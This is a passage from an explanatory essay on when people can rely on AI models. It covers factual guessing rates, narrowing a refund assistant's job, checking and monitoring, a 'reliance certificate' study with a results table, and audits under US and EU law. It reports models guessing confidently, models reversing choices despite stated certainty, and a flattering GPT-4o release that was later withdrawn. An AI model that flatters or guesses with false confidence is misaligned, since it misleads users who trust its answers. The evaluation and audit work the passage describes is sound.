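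Users would have an easier task if models declined to answer instead of guessing. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, uses a test of factual knowledge called AA-Omniscience to measure how often a model guessed on the questions it failed to answer correctly. The rate for GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort was 59%, according to the firm's *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...* (November 2026). Its *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...* (October 2026) gave rates of 50% for Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

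Suppose two models each answer 80 of 100 questions correctly. If one guesses on 59% of the other 20, it gives about 12 wrong answers, and 87% of the answers a user receives are right. If the other guesses on only 4%, it gives about one wrong answer, and 99% are right. A user therefore has far better grounds for accepting an answer from the second model, although both answer the same number of questions correctly. The guessing rates come from factual questions, so they may not predict how often a model guesses in other kinds of work.

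### Rules for using "magic"

In DevelopSense's *AI and Rapid Software Testing*, Bach and Bolton call systems magical when their behaviour is "neither controlled nor understood, nor otherwise known to be safe", and advise against relying on magic for anything that matters very much. They say that people who have no alternative should rely on it as little as possible and test it (which requires a testable product), and that they must disclaim anything they can't test.

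The last part of the definition allows for a system that nobody understands but that people know to be safe in some other way. A good track record on a fixed version can show that the system is safe for a limited use, so whether a product counts as magic depends partly on how people use it.

The shop can rely less on magic by narrowing the assistant's job. Ordinary code can look up the purchase date from the order number and compare it with the 30-day limit, so the model only has to find the order number and write the reply. The model then no longer decides who gets a refund, though it can still misread the number or promise a refund that the code has rejected.

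Checking outputs works well where a check is easy and doesn't depend on the model. *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery* (Duede, 2022) describes mathematicians who suspected a link between the geometric and algebraic properties of knots. They trained a network to predict an algebraic property, the signature, from the geometric ones. It was right about 78% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. They then identified the three geometric quantities that contributed most to its success and used them to form a conjecture. The network's opacity did no harm because the network only helped them find a conjecture, which mathematicians could judge by ordinary proof.

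Many checks are slow. Bolton points out that a model can write code in almost no time, but that people need much longer to review, test and fix it. They may also overestimate the time saved if they judge by feel instead of timing the whole job. If checking an answer takes as long as producing one, the model saves little time, and users will be tempted to skip the check.

Monitoring after release catches some of what earlier tests missed. Zhao suggests light monitoring between fuller rounds of testing. If an update makes the assistant fail on 1% of messages, the shop's weekly check of 100 conversations has a 63% chance of including a failure in the first week and a 98% chance within four weeks. Some customers will already have received wrong answers by then, so monitoring suits mistakes that the shop can correct afterward.

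A disclaimer is the weakest of these measures because it may stop some customers from relying on the assistant but gives nobody a reason to trust it. If the shop has tested the assistant only in English and Spanish, it should tell customers so and ideally pass messages in other languages to staff.

### A certificate for a single recommendation

Many of the questions on which people seek advice have no answer they can look up. For such cases, *Epistemic Warrant for LLM Recommendations* (Vardi and Sedoc, 2026) proposes a "reliance certificate", which grades the support for a single recommendation by how well it survives a series of tests. The certificate applies to choices between two options, such as whether a laptop or a tablet is better for college students.

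The procedure is to ask the model the question once, record its choice, and then ask the same question ten more times. The next step is to change the presentation without changing the decision, for example by swapping the order of the options or asking which is worse. If the choice reverses in any of these tests, the recommendation gets the grade No Warrant.

If the recommendation does not change, the next eight questions cover narrower cases, such as engineering students. If it reverses in any of these, it gets Conditional Warrant, meaning the user should find out which case applies to them. The final eight questions cover broader or related cases, such as high-school students. A recommendation that reverses here gets Basic Warrant, and one that passes every test gets Strong Warrant. The process takes about 30 extra queries.

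Vardi and Sedoc tried this on 100 questions with seven models:

| Model | No Warrant | Conditional | Basic | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 | 26 | 13 | 36 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 30 | 25 | 14 | 31 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 39 | 17 | 12 | 32 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 43 | 20 | 11 | 26 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 47 | 17 | 9 | 27 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 78 | 8 | 5 | 9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 81 | 3 | 1 | 15 |

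Even the best model contradicted itself on a quarter of the questions when nothing about the decision had changed. Stated confidence did not reliably show which answers would change. One question asked whether it is better for a musician to sell 100 tickets in a 100-seat venue or 750 in a 1,000-seat venue. Llama-3.3-70B and GPT-5.4 mini both reported 100% confidence, but both reversed their choice when asked again and when the question was presented differently. Claude Haiku 4.5 reported only 45% confidence when choosing between Spanish and Russian as the more useful language to learn, but its choice stayed the same in every test.

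Vardi and Sedoc had no correct answers to compare the grades with, so they looked for indirect evidence that the grades were meaningful. They put each question to about 20 people and found that people tended to agree more on questions with higher grades. The correlation was between 0.37 and 0.59 for six of the models and weaker for the seventh. They also tested the models on 40 other questions whose grades experts had set or checked in advance. GPT-5.6 Sol matched the expected grade on 60% of these and GPT-4.1 nano on 30%, compared with 25% for guessing.

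The certificate is more useful as a warning than as an endorsement, because people can agree on a mistake, and a model that learned it from their writing may repeat it in every test. The grade also depends on the number of tests, since a single reversal is enough to fail. A model with a 5% chance of reversing its choice on each repeat would have a 40% chance of failing over ten repeats. Vardi and Sedoc don't treat every reversal as a defect, since a model may change its choice because the two options are about equally good.

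### Outside audits and the law

Customers can't run tests like these for every product, so they depend partly on outside auditors. Without internal access, an auditor can find faults but can't estimate how often customers encounter them, because that also requires knowing what customers ask. The company's logs can provide that information.

Counting a system's faults is a poor substitute for estimating how often it fails. Zhao cites a study of nine large IBM programs in which about a third of the faults each caused a failure only once in roughly 5,000 years of use. Fixing 100 such faults would prevent 0.02 failures a year, while fixing one fault that causes a failure every five years would prevent ten times as many.

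Access to the weights and training data improves the chances of finding a hidden problem, as Anthropic's auditing game suggested. Even then, an auditor can reasonably report only which failures they looked for, how thoroughly they looked and how common each could still be.

Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, is the first US state law to require large frontier developers to undergo annual independent audits, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). An annual audit is better suited to examining a company's procedures than to examining each of its models. OpenAI began withdrawing the flattering version of GPT-4o three days after finishing its release, so a yearly audit could easily have missed it.

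The EU's AI Act requires makers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, including by trying to provoke failures, and to report serious incidents. They may test the models themselves or bring in outsiders. The Act sets further duties for uses it classes as high-risk, such as assessing creditworthiness. These duties, which take effect in stages, include logging, human oversight, monitoring after release and a new assessment after a substantial modification.

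EU data protection law gives people a right to contest certain automated decisions. For many high-risk uses, the AI Act adds a right to an explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Such an explanation would help the loan applicant find a wrongly recorded salary, and the bank could provide it without knowing how the model works inside.
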